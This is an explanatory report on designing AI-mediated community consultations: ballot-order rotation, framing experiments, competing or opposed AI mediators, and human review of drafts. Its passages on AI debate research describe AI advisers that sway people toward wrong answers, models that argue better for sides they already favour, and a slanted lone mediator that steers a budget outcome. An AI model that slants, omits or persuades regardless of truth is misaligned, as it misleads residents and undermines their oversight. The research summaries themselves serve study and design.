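A convenor who has fixed the order of votes still has to decide how each ballot orders and words its options. The convenor can rotate both, showing different participants different versions so that each option appears equally often in each position and each wording is used equally often. Election officials have rotated candidates' names for decades, and researchers have measured how much a name's position affects its share of the vote.

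### One draw or a rotation

California officials make a random alphabet by putting the 26 letters into identical capsules, shaking the container and drawing the letters in public. According to Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, this alphabet sets the order of candidates for statewide races in the first of 80 assembly districts. In each later district, the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one place.

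North Carolina makes one random draw for ballot order across the whole state. According to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *State Board Randomly Determines Ballot Order for 2026 Elections* (2025), a bingo machine produced the letter F in December 2025 and a coin landed on tails, so candidates in 2026 were listed in reverse alphabetical order by surname, starting with F. Municipal contests kept the ordinary alphabetical order.

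North Carolina's random draw doesn't give every candidate the same chance of being listed first. If Adams, Baker and Young are the only candidates, Young is listed first in 25 of the 52 possible draws, Baker in 24 and Adams in three, because the gaps between their initials differ. California's method gives all three the same chance.

Even a fair draw gives one option the advantage of being listed first. Suppose 51% of voters prefer X and 49% prefer Y, and the option listed first gains two points of the vote from the other. If a single draw sets the order for every ballot, Y has a 50% chance of being listed first, in which case it wins by 51 to 49. Rotation puts each option first on half of the ballots, so the two gains cancel out and X wins.

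The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot Order* (2025), a guide for election officials, calls a random alphabet a good first step and suggests working towards rotation. Ballots with a single order are easier to proofread and audit than rotated ones.

### How much the top position is worth

Ho and Imai used California's lottery to measure the primacy effect, the extra support an option gets from being first on the list. They analysed results for 473 candidates in statewide elections between 1978 and 2002. The table shows the average percentage-point gain from the top position compared with all lower positions.

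| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.2 |
| Libertarian | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

A candidate's position on the ballot made no detectable difference for the two major parties in general elections, where party labels give voters a lot of information. In a primary, voters choose among candidates from the same party, so the label doesn't help them and position matters more. Ho and Imai suggest that considering each candidate takes effort, and that some voters stop once they find a name they can accept.

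They estimate that position may have changed the winner in up to 7 of 59 primaries, or 12%. This is a maximum, because it includes races in which only the upper end of the estimated effect reached the winning margin. A caption in the same paper gives the number as four.

A more recent study, *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025), examined 29,076 local elections in California between 1995 and 2021, in which ballots don't show candidates' parties. Being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 points.

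Among candidates who weren't already in office, the top position added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. Rotation puts each option first equally often, but the gains don't cancel out exactly if some options benefit more than others. Among a mediator's drafts, the least familiar proposal might gain the most.

Other studies differ on the size of the effect. *A Bayesian take on ballot order effects* (2018), a blog post, quotes Darren Grant's study of the 2014 primaries and runoffs in Texas, where each county randomizes the ballot order. In judicial and other low-profile races, moving from last place to first raised a candidate's share by nearly ten points. But the MIT Election Lab describes research finding that some candidates in California's 1998 general election lost votes by being listed first.

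Part of the advantage of being listed first may come from campaigns rather than voters' habits. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz found that campaigns raised and spent more money when their candidate was at the top of the ballot. A mediator's draft usually has no campaign, so this part of the effect probably won't carry over to mediation. But a draft takes longer to read than a name, which could make people more likely to stop at the first acceptable one.

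### Yes-or-no votes and ranked ballots

Position seems to matter much less when people vote yes or no on each option. Texas has drawn the order of its ballot propositions by lot since 1986. Across 240 propositions up to 2015, a proposition's position had practically no correlation with its approval (−0.01). Someone choosing one candidate from a list can stop at the first acceptable name, but voting yes on one proposition doesn't settle the next.

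Propositions on longer ballots got less support, by about 0.4 points for each extra proposition. The number of propositions wasn't randomly assigned, so this may only mean that long ballots contain weaker proposals. Still, a short list is easier to read, and a convenor can reduce the influence of order by asking residents to approve or reject each draft separately.

Ranking brings a different problem because some people fill in the ballot by following a pattern, such as numbering the options from top to bottom. Atsusaka (2024), in *Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates*, estimated how often this happened in Alaska's 2022 Senate race, where the candidate order rotated across 40 districts. Each of four rankings was more common in districts where it matched the printed order. The differences suggest that between 0.6% and 3% of voters who ranked all four candidates simply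 went down the list.

Surveys may have a bigger problem. Atsusaka asked 354 Alaskans to rank the candidates in two races, twice for each race, with the candidates listed in random order each time. Of those analysed, 31% in one race and 37% in the other entered the same pattern of numbers both times, although no more than 3% had seen the same order twice. People answering an online survey may be less careful than voters, but a consultation on a website is probably more like the survey than an election.

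When voters simply number the options from top to bottom, randomizing the order stops their ballots from consistently favouring one option, but those ballots can still affect a close result. In a group of six residents, one such ballot can decide which draft wins.

### What courts have required

American courts have disagreed about whether officials must address the advantage of being listed first on a ballot. Tobriner (1975), in *Gould v. Grubb*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that the city of Santa Monica couldn't list incumbents first. The court also rejected alphabetical order. A brief supporting the city argued that someone has to be first, so it might as well be the incumbent. Tobriner replied that rotation can largely remove the advantage. He called rotation the most equitable system, but the court let legislatures choose other neutral methods, such as a lottery.

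Federal appeals courts have been less willing to intervene. Florida gives the top ballot position to the party that won the last election for governor. A trial judge found that this gave the party an advantage of about five points and blocked the law, but the Eleventh Circuit ordered the judge to dismiss the case. Pryor (2020) wrote in *Jacobson v. Florida Secretary of State* that the voters hadn't proved an injury and had sued the wrong official, and that judges had no workable standard for a fair order.

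In *Nelson v. Warner*, a West Virginia case, the Fourth Circuit (2021) was willing to consider the question. It held that a neutral rule for listing candidates generally places at most a modest burden on people's rights, even if some candidates lose votes because of it. The trial court then dismissed the complaint, according to a case summary by McGinnis (2025).

These cases concern elections, and neither appeals court found that position has no effect. But residents who object to the order of a mediator's drafts shouldn't count on a judge to change it, so the convenor should put rotation in the rules from the start.

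### Rotating the order of drafts

Rotating drafts on a website takes almost no effort. Three drafts have six possible orders. A simple rotation uses three of them (ABC, BCA and CAB) and puts each draft in each position equally often, but A still comes before B in two of the three. Using all six orders corrects this, and each resident in a group of six can get a different one. Eight drafts have 40,320 orders, too many for a small group to cover, so the software could instead shuffle the list once for every eight participants and give each of them a different rotation of it.

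The software should assign orders at random to individuals, not to whole neighbourhoods. Ho and Imai show how assigning orders by area can mislead. An earlier study had found that in California in 2000, George W. Bush did more than nine points better where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. But the share of registered Republicans varied with his position in almost the same way, which his position can't have caused. California had drawn one order at random and then rotated the names through districts numbered from north to south, so Bush happened to be first in more Republican places.

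When Ho and Imai compared the top position with all the others, the estimate fell to about one point, which could easily be due to chance. The Center for Civic Design still cites the ten-point figure as the largest effect on record.

The order should also stay unknown until the drafts are final. The Center for Civic Design advises election officials to publish the order only after candidates can no longer enter the race, and the same precaution would stop an operator from adding or rewriting drafts to suit the draw. The Center prefers bingo machines to computers because people can watch them work, and because a computer won't produce the same result twice. A convenor can make the computer's result repeatable by drawing a number in public and using it as the software's starting value, so that anyone who has the software can reproduce every participant's order.

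### Why wordings are harder to rotate than names

Rotation removes the choice of which option comes first, but someone must still choose which wordings to include. Three options have exactly six possible orders, whereas a proposal can be worded in any number of ways, and someone has to write each version.

Rewording a proposal can change what people are voting on, unlike reordering the names on a ballot. "Sixteen-year-olds, who can work and pay tax, would get a vote" includes everyone aged 16. Without the commas, the sentence could limit the vote to those with jobs. An AI mediator that writes dozens of versions can easily make a change like this, and its operator may not notice.

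The remedies also differ. A voter can largely overcome the effect of order by reading the whole ballot carefully, since the information is the same wherever it appears. Careful reading protects less against framing. In the experiment with unemployment figures, the majority choice changed even though the numbers were equivalent.

The convenor should first settle the substance of the proposal in a short list of what would change, when, for whom and at what cost. Each framing must be consistent with this list, and participants should be able to open the list from the ballot.

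### Three framings and 120 residents

Suppose a council wants to know whether residents support lowering the voting age for local elections to 16. It randomly assigns 40 residents to each of three framings of the question.

| Framing | Supporters out of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Sixteen-year-olds, who can work and pay tax, would get a vote in local elections." | 25 | 62.5% |
| "The minimum age for voting in local elections would fall from 18 to 16." | 22 | 55% |
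| "Sixteen-year-olds, who are still legally children, would get a vote in local elections." | 19 | 47.5% |

Altogether, 66 of the 120 residents (55%) are in favour. If everyone had read the tax framing and responded like the 40 who did, 75 would have been in favour. With the framing about children, only 57 would have been, and the proposal would not have had a majority. Rotation prevents whoever writes the ballot from choosing between these results.

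The council can't tell from the 15-point gap between the highest and lowest framings whether the wording had a large effect or none. If wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about four times in ten because of who happened to read which framing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the tax framing and the framing about children runs from about −7 to 37 points.

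To find out, it needs more people. The usual formula for the number of people in each of two groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two levels of support. The number 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With support at 62.5% and 47.5%, *n* is about 170, so three framings need about 510 residents. This assumes that the council decides beforehand which two framings to compare. A test for any difference among the three needs about 210 people per framing.

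The required number rises again if residents discuss the proposal before voting. People at the same table should then be given the same framing, and they will influence one another, so each additional person at a table provides less new information. With tables of eight and a modest correlation of 0.05 between people at the same table, the required number rises from 170 to about 230.

Many consultations have too few participants to reliably detect whether wording affects responses. Rotation still limits the influence of any one wording, but the convenor shouldn't treat a small difference in responses between framings as evidence that wording doesn't matter.

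The 55% also depends on wording, because it is an average over three framings, and a different set would give a different average. If the council had given 40 more residents a framing about the cost of updating the electoral register, and 14 of them had been in favour, the total in favour would have been 80 out of 160, which is not a majority.

### Who should write the framings

Supporters and opponents should each write the same number of framings, and someone both sides accept should write a plain one. If supporters had written two framings like the one about tax and opponents had written only one, average support would have been 57.5%. With the numbers reversed, it would have been 52.5%. That five-point difference could decide a close vote, and residents who each see only one framing could not notice the imbalance.

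An AI mediator can draft each framing and check that it matches the facts on the list. But people from each side should approve the framing that represents them, because a model may present one side's weakest argument. The convenor could also have rival AI systems write the framings, though those systems may share a slant.

Each side should be able to object to the other's framing if it contains a false statement or changes the proposal, but not just because they find it unpleasant. The words "still legally children" may annoy supporters, but if accurate, they express a consideration that many opponents care about. The convenor should also set a common length, since a side with three paragraphs has more room to persuade than one with a single sentence.

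Two sides may not cover the range of opinion. Some residents may care mainly about whether schools prepare teenagers to vote, which neither side's framing would include. The convenor could read a sample of the submissions for concerns missing from every framing, then add a framing or put them in the background information that everyone receives.

### When the framings disagree

Before seeing any results, the convenor should decide what to do if they conflict. If every framing produces a majority for the same side, the choice among them didn't decide the outcome, and the convenor can report the overall figure alongside the result for each framing.

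If the framings produce different majorities, as in the example, one option is to require a majority under each. With small groups, this rule rejects proposals largely by chance. Suppose true support is 55% whatever the wording. All three groups would show a majority only about a third of the time with 40 people per framing, and about 70% of the time with 170. The rule also favours the status quo, since a proposal fails if it falls short under just one framing.

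A better response is to treat the disagreement as a reason for further discussion. The convenor can show everyone all three framings and the results for each, give residents time to discuss them, and then hold a final vote on the plain text. People who supported the proposal because of the point about tax would then have to consider the point about legal adulthood, and vice versa. If there is no time for a second vote, the convenor can use the overall figure, as long as it announced this rule beforehand and publishes the split.

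A clear difference in responses between framings can be useful to the council because it suggests that some residents haven't settled how much weight to give competing considerations. The council might then try the change in one election before making it permanent, or find out what worries people about the age limit.

In a group of six, giving each framing to two people achieves little. Everyone should instead read all the framings, in rotated order, and vote on the plain text. They would then have the same information, and only the order would differ.

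### What rotation costs

Rotating the wording means that residents read different texts. If one resident objects to the word "children" and the next has never seen it, they may argue about the word before they realise that their ballots differ. A consensus statement also has to be a single text, so the convenor should rotate wordings only while testing opinion and use one text for the final vote. Somebody still has to choose that text's wording, but by then residents will have seen the alternatives.

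Changing the order of options causes less trouble than changing their wording, though it can confuse people who talk about "the second option". Each option should keep a fixed name, such as "the trial" or "the school lessons", wherever it appears on screen. The names need checking too, because they frame the options. The convenor should tell participants in advance that orders or wordings differ, because those who find out by comparing screens may think somebody is manipulating them.

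Evidence from elections suggests that some people will make mistakes when the order of options varies. In the Florida case, officials testified that a fixed order prevents confusion, helps voters find their candidate and limits layout errors. Freeder and colleagues cite studies from Australia and South Korea that linked random order to more invalid votes. Two candidates named Dan Sullivan ran in Alaska's 2026 Senate race, and the MIT Election Lab notes that the state's rotation could put them next to each other, making it easier to vote for the wrong one. People could also confuse a mediator's near-identical drafts, so the ballot should highlight the words that differ.

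Rotation is easy to administer online but can be difficult on paper. A representative of a voting-machine company testified in the Florida case that the changes needed to rotate names could take up to a year. Three framings of each of three drafts, with all six orders of the drafts, give 162 versions of a ballot if the framings vary independently, or 648 in a consultation with four languages. The software builds these from nine texts per language, so someone has to check only 36 texts and make sure that the translations haven't changed the proposals.

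The most damaging error would be for the software to record a vote by its position on the screen and credit it to the wrong draft. The convenor can catch this by having staff cast test votes in every order and compare the totals with the votes they entered. For three drafts this takes perhaps an hour, and staff should repeat the test whenever the operator changes the software.

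## Using several mediators that compete or oppose one another

Rotation gives every draft a fair place on the ballot, but it can't add a draft the mediator never wrote. A convenor can make such gaps less likely by using more than one AI system. Residents can then compare drafts from different systems, or read one system's objections to another's drafts. This takes longer and helps only if the systems differ in ways that matter to the decision.

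### Three designs

With *parallel mediators*, the convenor sends all the submissions to several mediators, which each write their own drafts for residents to vote on. Unlike in the Habermas Machine, the drafts come from several models, and no reward model discards any before residents see them. The convenor sets a common length and allows each mediator perhaps two drafts. Residents rank the drafts without knowing which mediator wrote them, with "no joint statement" as an extra option. The Schulze method suits this vote because near-identical drafts don't split it.

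*Opposed mediators* each work for one side. One might write for residents who want to lower the voting age and the other for residents who want to keep it at 18. Each submits a draft with reasons, reads the other's, and revises its own once or twice. Residents vote between the two final drafts, then between the winner and the status quo. The convenor could instead ask a third system to merge the drafts, but that system would then have most of the discretion.

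In a *mediator with a critic* design, the mediator writes a single draft, and a separate system, the critic, lists what the draft leaves out of the submissions, linking each item to the relevant submissions. The mediator then revises the draft or explains why it hasn't. In the example of the 300 residents, a critic could report that nine submissions mention young carers but no summary does. Residents then accept or reject the final draft, with any unresolved items printed beside it.

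| Design | What residents read | Who picks the text | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel mediators | Four to six drafts | Residents, by ranking | Many possible compromises |
| Opposed mediators | Two drafts with reasons and replies | Residents, in two votes | Two clear sides |
| Mediator with a critic | One draft and a list of omissions | Residents, by accepting or rejecting | Thousands of submissions |

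### One budget and two mediators

Suppose three committee members are deciding how much to add to the budget for evening buses. They want $2,000, $5,000 and $9,000, and the status quo is no increase. Of any two amounts, each member prefers the one closer to their own.

A lone mediator that favors $10,000 can get $9,900 approved. The member who wants $5,000 will accept $9,900 if the only alternative is $0, because $9,900 is slightly closer to the amount she wants. The member who wants $9,000 also agrees, so the proposal passes two to one.

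A rival mediator that wants no increase could answer $9,900 with $200, which is slightly closer to $5,000 and wins the votes of the two members who want less. The first mediator could then answer with $9,700, and so on. The bidding ends at $5,000, because any other amount loses to it.

A rival that wants $8,000 achieves much less. Its proposal beats anything higher, so the first mediator can't get $9,900. The first mediator could beat $8,000 only with a lower amount, which it likes even less, so the committee ends up with $8,000.

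| What the rival wants | What the committee gets |
|---|---|
| No rival, or a rival that also wants $10,000 | Just under $10,000 |
| $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $5,000 | $5,000 |
| $0 | $5,000 |

Competition therefore helps only to the extent that the rivals' slants differ. Five mediators slanted toward amounts between $8,000 and $10,000 still produce an outcome of $8,000. A convenor who hires five vendors may face this problem, since models from different families often slant the same way.

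The mediators must also be able to revise their proposals. If the first proposes $9,000, its rival proposes $500 and neither can revise, the member in the middle prefers $9,000, and the rival has hardly helped. With two or more budgets, though, almost every package has a reply that beats it, so unlimited revisions would favour whichever mediator writes last. The convenor should fix the number of rounds and have both mediators submit at the same time.

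Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a more general result about one person who consults several AI systems. Roughly, the result requires some weighted average of the systems' aims to be close to the person's own. In their example, a doctor consults several AIs that each favour a different company's drugs. The biases cancel out in the average, leaving the aim of treating patients well. Under further conditions, consulting these competing AIs serves the doctor about as well as consulting a single AI that fully shared her aims.

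Two mediators with slants of +0.08 and −0.04 meet the first requirement for someone who wants no slant, because giving the second twice the weight brings the average to zero. Mediators with slants of +0.08 and +0.02 fail it because both lean the same way. The proof also assumes that developers choose how their systems behave with the competition in mind. A town that runs two off-the-shelf models with fixed instructions gets more choice, but not necessarily that kind of competition. A group caught in a voting cycle has no single aim for the average to match.

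### When competition brings out more information

A rival can also reveal facts that a lone mediator would leave out. People often use this to defend a free press and courts in which each side has its own lawyer. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that this argument doesn't always hold.

They describe two companies whose drugs each have a 20% chance of working well for a given consumer. Half of consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can reveal how well its own drug works or reveal nothing.

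| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% of consumers each | 40% for company 1, 20% for company 2 |
| Company 1 reveals | 20% for company 1, 40% for company 2 | 34% each |

Each drug company sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies had colluded, both would have revealed everything and sold more. The result also changes if each company can publish facts about the other's drug, because each then gains by publishing them.

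Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition can never leave people with less information than collusion would, whatever the competitors want, if and only if each competitor, acting alone, can add enough information to reach any possible result that is more informative. A company that can test only its own drug fails this condition.

For a convenor, this means giving every mediator all the submissions and letting each comment on the others' drafts. If one vendor collects the submissions and shares only a summary with its rival, the rival can't expose what the summary omits. Mediators that are allowed only to praise their own drafts are in the same position as the drug companies.

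The theorem assumes that information takes no resources to produce, that everyone reveals it at the same time, and that nobody can bury a fact under useless material. The last assumption is the least realistic for residents reading on their phones, which is a good reason for word limits. If mediators take turns, one may withhold a fact because revealing it would prompt its rival to reveal something worse. And if every mediator benefits from hiding something, such as how badly they all handle non-standard English, competition gives none of them a reason to reveal it.

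Other research is more encouraging about competition. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar competitors who each reveal information about their own proposal to win over one person. As the number of competitors grows, each reveals more, approaching full disclosure. Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* reports a laboratory experiment that compared one persuader with two who took turns in public. The two together revealed more than the one alone.

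### How people respond to competing frames

Mediators can also compete over emphasis when everybody already has the same facts. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested this in surveys. In one experiment, some people heard government spending on the poor described as a way to give people a chance to get ahead, some heard that it could mean higher taxes, and some heard both arguments. A second experiment set free speech against public safety in a question about an extremist group's rally.

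In framing experiments, people who heard only one frame moved towards the side it favoured, including many whose general values pointed the other way. People who heard both frames were more likely to choose the side that matched their values. This is good evidence for using opposed mediators, because it suggests that a second frame can undo some of the first one's influence. But the experiments gave both sides a familiar argument that many people already found convincing.

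Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, varied how convincing the arguments were. They first had people rate arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. Protecting open space was a strong frame for the plan and raising housing costs was a strong frame against it, while some other arguments were weak. They then gave new participants different combinations of strong and weak frames, with some frames repeated. They also ran a similar experiment about a hate group's rally.

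Two opposing strong frames largely cancelled each other out. A strong frame beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often, and weak frames sometimes backfired. "Strong" means only that people found the argument persuasive, so an exaggerated claim can beat a careful one.

Giving each side a mediator and the same number of words is not enough to balance them. If one mediator argues that 16-year-olds are "still legally children" and the other cites the administrative benefits of a single electoral register, the first will probably win even if the second point matters more. The convenor can ask 30 or 40 people outside the group to rate each side's main argument, and let a side replace its argument if it is rated weak. The convenor should also check the facts separately, because the ratings reward persuasive claims whether or not they are true.

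### AI debates with a right answer

Researchers have studied opposed AI systems mostly as a way for people to supervise AI that knows more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a judge picks the winner. They theorized that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In their first test, the debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to the judge, an image classifier. The classifier identified 88.9% of digits correctly from six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% from six random pixels.

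Tests with text, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave mixed results. In the earliest tests, short debates didn't help people answer questions about a passage, but later debates worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A public consultation resembles the more favourable case, because the mediators have read thousands of submissions that residents haven't.

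Two recent studies measured people's accuracy before and after they read opposing AI arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. In each session, a participant judged whether a claim was true, questioned either two opposed AI debaters or one AI adviser, and then judged the claim again. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using unfamiliar scientific topics and ensuring that about half the participants started with a false general belief.

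| Experiment | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman, two debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro, two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro, two debaters, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Carro, two debaters, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped in both experiments, but a single adviser didn't. Carro's debates raised the group's score by 16 points, but it started at 41%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and ended only moderately above chance. Rahman's gain is smaller but starts from a level above chance. It comes from 448 debate sessions, though many of these involved the same people because there were so few participants.

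Rahman's results for the single adviser are more direct evidence of the risk of using a lone mediator, because the adviser was persuasive whether it was right or wrong. When participants began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer in only 49% of 140 sessions. When they began with the wrong answer and the adviser argued for the right one, they switched in 75% of 83 sessions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing adviser would have had a reason to point out that evidence.

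Carro's results also suggest how a group should choose between opposing drafts. The group votes combined answers that people gave individually after reading a debate. Some of these people then discussed the debate in groups of two to four and answered again, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). This supports having residents read both sides and vote before they talk, at least on factual questions.

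An AI judge would be a poor substitute for that vote. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Requiring a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Newer models may judge better, but a convenor who lets an AI panel pick the winning draft still takes that choice away from the residents.

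### What this says about questions of value

Value disputes usually include factual questions. A dispute over whether 16-year-olds should vote, for example, includes whether they would turn out and what updating the electoral register would cost. The experiments apply fairly directly to these factual questions, though nobody can score residents' accuracy on whether 16-year-olds should vote. A convenor could ask opposing mediators to debate the facts before residents vote on the proposal.

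The single adviser would probably influence people on questions of value too, because it moved them whichever answer it defended, but the hope that the better-founded side will tend to win doesn't carry over to these questions. Sniderman and Theriault measured whether people's choices fit their own wider values, which is the nearest equivalent to accuracy here. A convenor could also ask residents the same question again a week later. If many have changed their minds, the vote may have reflected how the arguments were written more than residents' views.

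In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded which side each of four models favoured on 145 moral and other contested questions, then had the models debate those questions in front of an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they already favoured. If both mediators favour lowering the voting age, the one assigned to argue against it may therefore be less persuasive, even if it follows its instructions. Having the two models swap sides for half of the residents would cancel out differences in their skill, but it would not remove the effect of a lean they share.

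The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round. When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one that fitted the judge's described personality. A convenor should therefore assign the sides and have both mediators write at the same time. These results come from an AI judge, so they may not hold for people, but both precautions are easy to take.

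### Reading time and style

Two mediators that each write three turns of 100 words give residents 600 words to read. Six parallel drafts as long as the Habermas Machine's statements come to about 750 words. Either takes about three minutes to read, but judging takes longer. Rahman's sessions, in which people asked questions and explained their answers, averaged 11 minutes. Tessler and colleagues report that a full round with the Habermas Machine took about 15 minutes per question.

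At 11 minutes per issue, a resident would need nearly an hour and a half to judge eight issues, and 300 residents would need 440 hours in total. The convenor could instead randomly assign each resident two issues, which would take 22 minutes and leave about 75 people judging each issue. The other residents would either vote on that issue without having read the exchange or leave the vote to those who had.

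People who are short of time may choose the draft that sounds best. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 points on average, whether or not it was right. They used only changes that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter less. Giving all drafts the same length and format would remove some of these differences. Having one system rewrite every draft in the same style would remove more, but that system could introduce its own slant.

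### Division and deadlock

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that assigning mediators to sides would make residents more hostile to one another. People who argued for their own view against an AI partner softened their position and thought better of their opponents. The effects, measured against writing an essay alone, were small to moderate (0.33 standard deviations for hostility towards the other side and 0.43 for opinions on the issue). People who had to argue against their own view instead read an AI's eloquent defence of it, which seemed to discourage them from reconsidering.

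That finding is reassuring about reading opposing arguments, but it comes from private conversations with no neighbours watching. Using opposed mediators also suggests to residents that there are two sides before anyone has voted. In Taiwan's Uber consultation, many people wanted Uber to stay under stricter rules, and neither a mediator for Uber nor one against it would have represented them well. Parallel mediators are a better choice when opinion doesn't divide neatly in two. If the convenor does use opposed mediators, it should name them after proposals rather than groups of residents.

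A debate may also end without a text that anyone wants to adopt. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents represented the people affected by an ethical dilemma. Three rounds of debate alone led to full consensus in only 6% of cases. When the agents saw a synthesis of their positions, none rejected it outright, but each demanded a different change. In a second set of 60 debates, 38 went on to a stage that combined a synthesis with a vote, and 35 of those ended in full consensus.

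People may be more stubborn than these agents, so a convenor shouldn't expect such high agreement. The synthesis also again gives a single drafter control of the text. A safer way out of a deadlock is to let residents vote on the two drafts unchanged and publish the synthesis as a third option.

### Mediators that converge

Mediators can become too similar even if their operators don't coordinate. Carro and colleagues (2026) worried that AI debaters trained to be truthful would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to its assigned line of reasoning. If the operators of parallel mediators all reward them for predicted endorsement, that will also push the mediators towards the same inoffensive compromise.

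Some convergence is desirable, as in the bus example, where competition works by pushing both mediators to $5,000. Convergence becomes a problem when the drafts also leave out the same things, because residents can then choose only between different wordings of the same content. To check for this, the convenor can have someone list the separate proposals in each draft. If six drafts contain only four proposals between them and the submissions contain 15, the extra mediators have added little. Giving each mediator a different brief, such as "propose the boldest change a majority might accept" or "keep as much of the current rule as possible", should widen the range.

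A critic can also miss the same issues as the mediator. Suppose the mediator omits 20% of the issues that only a few residents raise. If the critic overlooks 30% of those omissions, 6% of the rare issues are still missing. If the critic comes from the same model and overlooks 80% of them, 16% are still missing. A convenor can estimate both rates by planting unusual proposals, as when testing a single mediator.

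Critics can also overcorrect. Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine's first statements represented majorities and minorities in proportion to their size, but its revisions gave minority views too much weight after participants critiqued the first statements. A list of omissions could have the same effect, since minority views are the most likely to be missing. Printing the number of submissions beside each item lets residents judge how much weight it deserves. A limit of about ten items would stop the critic from burying an important omission among trivial ones.

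*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared AI judges who saw only an answer, judges who also saw a critic's opening objection, and judges who saw a full exchange. The convenor can use a similar comparison to measure what the critic contributes. A town could split 90 residents into three groups of 30, showing one the draft alone, another the draft with the critic's list, and the third the draft with the list and the mediator's reply. With groups this small, only a large difference in support for the draft would show up clearly. But residents could also say whether anything important was missing, and their answers would be useful even if the vote was too close to interpret.

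## Human review of AI-written options and statements

AI critics can find gaps in a draft, but people should still check it before the group votes. The convenor's rules should state who checks the draft, what they compare it with and what they may change, because otherwise a quick glance by an official could count as human review.

### Who checks what

| Reviewer | What they compare | What they may do | What they may miss |
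|---|---|---|---|
| The authors of the opinions | The draft with what they wrote | Correct the account of their own view | Errors about other people |
| A facilitator | The draft with a sample of submissions | Send it back with reasons | Errors outside the sample |
| A panel of residents chosen by lot | The ballot with the submissions and any objections | Approve it or add a missing option | Problems that nobody has reported |

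A facilitator who reads widely can spot omitted ideas that individual authors can't. The convenor should limit how many times the facilitator may send a draft back, perhaps to two, because a facilitator with unlimited rejections could keep rejecting drafts until they get one they like.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a facilitator could instead edit the machine's drafts before sharing them. This is quicker, but participants rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators, and they might extend that trust to a facilitator's edits. The convenor should therefore tell them when a person has changed the text.

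### Four faults to look for

Reviewers can use a short checklist. Several queries arise when they apply it to the six residents' draft ("Most of us would let 16-year-olds vote in local elections, as a trial, if schools teach more about government").

- **Invented opinions.** Every claim should match something in the submissions. All six residents want better civics lessons, but the word "if" makes the lessons a condition. Did anyone ask for that?
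- **Missing options.** The reviewer should list the proposals in the submissions before opening the draft. Two residents want to keep the voting age at 18, and the draft doesn't mention this.
- **Loaded words.** People on each side should accept the description. "Let 16-year-olds vote" presents the change as lifting a restriction, and opponents may prefer "lower the voting age".
- **Merged positions.** "Most of us" combines two residents who want a lower voting age with two who would accept it for local elections only. The reviewer should check that all four would agree to a trial.

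In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), experienced researchers found similar faults in a tool that sorts responses to British government consultations. The tool sometimes read too much into a response and occasionally got the writer's attitude wrong.

### How readily reviewers accept the AI's answers

The department's tool lists the themes in a set of responses, then labels each response with the themes it mentions. The evaluation compared these labels with people's labels, using a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the AI misses a theme or adds a wrong one. The tool scored 0.75 when people had labelled the responses without seeing its labels, and 0.93 when researchers had started from its labels and corrected them.

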